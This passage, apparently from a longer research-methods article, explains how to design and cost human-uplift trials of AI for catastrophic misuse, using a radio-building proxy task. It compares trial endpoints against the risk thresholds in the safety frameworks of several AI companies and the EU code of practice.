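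The method uses information from people who fail, so it is less prone to a floor effect. But when few people finish, minor outcomes can dominate the result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, comparing each of the 77 people who had AI with each of the 76 who didn't would give 5,852 pairs. In 89% of them, neither person completed the three core tasks, so partial progress would decide almost the whole result. If AI had mainly helped people start, a reader might wrongly conclude that it had helped them succeed.

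Researchers should therefore report how many pairs each outcome decided. For the radio, each group won two pairs on finishing, the group without AI won one on speed, the AI group won two on steps and the other group one, and the AI group won one on persistence. The AI group's lead comes entirely from the less important outcomes, which makes the win ratio a poor primary endpoint for a trial about catastrophic harm, though it is useful as a secondary one.

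### Limiting false alarms

The stricter threshold also cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 40% to 5% when there are ten independent tests and no real effect.

Researchers can further reduce the chance of a false alarm by setting the order of the tests before the trial and moving to the next test only if the last one was significant. In the radio trial, they would test finishing first, then quitting after a failure, then the price of another session. The chance of any false alarm stays at 0.5% because they stop at the first measure that AI doesn't affect, unless that test gives a false alarm.

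The drawback is that one unlucky early result rules out all later claims. Under this rule, Hong and colleagues could not have made a formal claim about time saved on cell culture, because their primary endpoint showed no effect. They could still have reported the saving as something to test in another trial.

The plan should define each measure exactly, for example by counting someone as having given up after three weeks without a visit. Otherwise, researchers could try one, two and three weeks and choose whichever gives the most striking result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows a single primary outcome or a composite with weights that researchers justify beforehand. If they later change the primary outcome, they should report both analyses.

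That paper has 33 guidelines, on topics from recruitment to data sharing. They include giving the control group an interface that looks the same but has no AI, and watching for unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better research, and according to the paper, some teams will find them demanding.

### What it would cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 per participant. A radio workshop would be much cheaper to equip than a biology laboratory. With the bonuses above, paying all 1,020 participants would cost about $290,000, not counting rent and staff. METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so trials with people aren't always more expensive than benchmarks.

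Staff may be harder to find than money, as with the Active Site trial, since the radio trial would need people to run a workshop every evening and deal with a thousand participants. Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want organisations to share a library of standard tasks, so that each team doesn't have to develop and pilot its own. A shared task would also make trials easier to compare. One interviewee complained that companies' published reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project.

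Building a radio is still only a stand-in task. A trial using it could show whether AI helps people persist through confusing failures, but someone who enjoys electronics may not behave like someone planning an attack. The trial also can't show whether a model knows enough biology to be dangerous. Researchers would need to combine its results on quitting with those of laboratory trials on ability, and to check that AI affects quitting similarly in different kinds of task.

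### What the risk thresholds depend on

AI companies publish thresholds at which they will strengthen their safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the thresholds for "High" capability, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the higher "Critical" threshold for hacking.

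Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes the kinds of risk that companies must assess but lets the companies set their own levels.

| Policy | What would cross the threshold or count as a risk | What it depends on | What researchers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use one | Ability | Success rate |
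| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | AI gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Ability | Success rate |
| OpenAI, Critical, hacking | AI attacks many well-defended systems without human help | Ability of the AI alone | The model's own success, with no trial of people |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | AI replaces experts so rare that there may be only hundreds | Number of capable people | Success of teams with AI and without such an expert |
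| OpenAI, High, hacking | AI removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale | Cost and time | Human time and money per successful attack |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI replaces all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Cost and time | Cost of equivalent work, and speed of progress |
| EU code, weapons and hacking | AI significantly lowers barriers to entry or increases the damage | Number of capable people, and severity | Difficulty reduction, and harm per success |
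| Google DeepMind, weapons and hacking | AI helps enough to add severe expected harm | All of these | Success, difficulty, number of attempts and severity |

A success rate is a suitable measure for the two thresholds about novices and known weapons if the trial has the right control group. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is hard to reproduce because people searching the web today can find pages that AI wrote, even if the trial blocks AI summaries in search results, as Hong and colleagues did. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023, which would give the control group more help than OpenAI's comparison would.

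The thresholds about cost and scale require a measure of difficulty, because AI can save skilled attackers time without changing their success rate. For hacking, Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set the threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources needed for a serious attack. A revision later that year replaced this threshold with one based on expected harm, which covers more of the risk but is much harder to test.

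The EU code's phrase "barriers to entry" comes closest to describing difficulty reduction. The barrier could be a lack of knowledge, money, time or willingness to keep trying, and a success rate among people paid to stay in the trial would miss the last of these. The code lists trials of this kind among the methods companies can use, but doesn't require any particular endpoint. OpenAI covers legal requirements in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to use its own thresholds alongside it.

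Anthropic's policy on known weapons is also broader than the threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That likelihood depends on how many people start, how many give up, and how many could succeed. Anthropic already has safeguards for this threshold and plans to keep them, so a trial that measured quitting would be most useful for judging how much risk remains with those safeguards. The group that loses AI halfway would be relevant to one safeguard, banning users.

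OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for hacking. A model that can attack well-defended systems by itself doesn't need a persistent user, so a trial of novices couldn't settle how dangerous it is. Trials could still show how much skill and effort people need to direct such a model or to get round its safeguards.

The wording of these thresholds may change. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

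The weapons thresholds also use "significantly" and "meaningful" without attaching numbers, which no trial can supply, and companies could apply these words to either percentage points or ratios. METR advises companies to think beforehand about which results would make them act, and gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect than the Active Site trial found. Companies could set similar levels for difficulty, such as halving the rate at which people quit or cutting the work per attack by 90%.

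Companies would have to run the trial well before a release. METR notes that they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, while the radio trial alone takes ten weeks. METR argues that a company can release a model first and tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, as long as the risk in the meantime is tolerable. But a company can't tighten the safeguards on a model it has already published for anyone to download.
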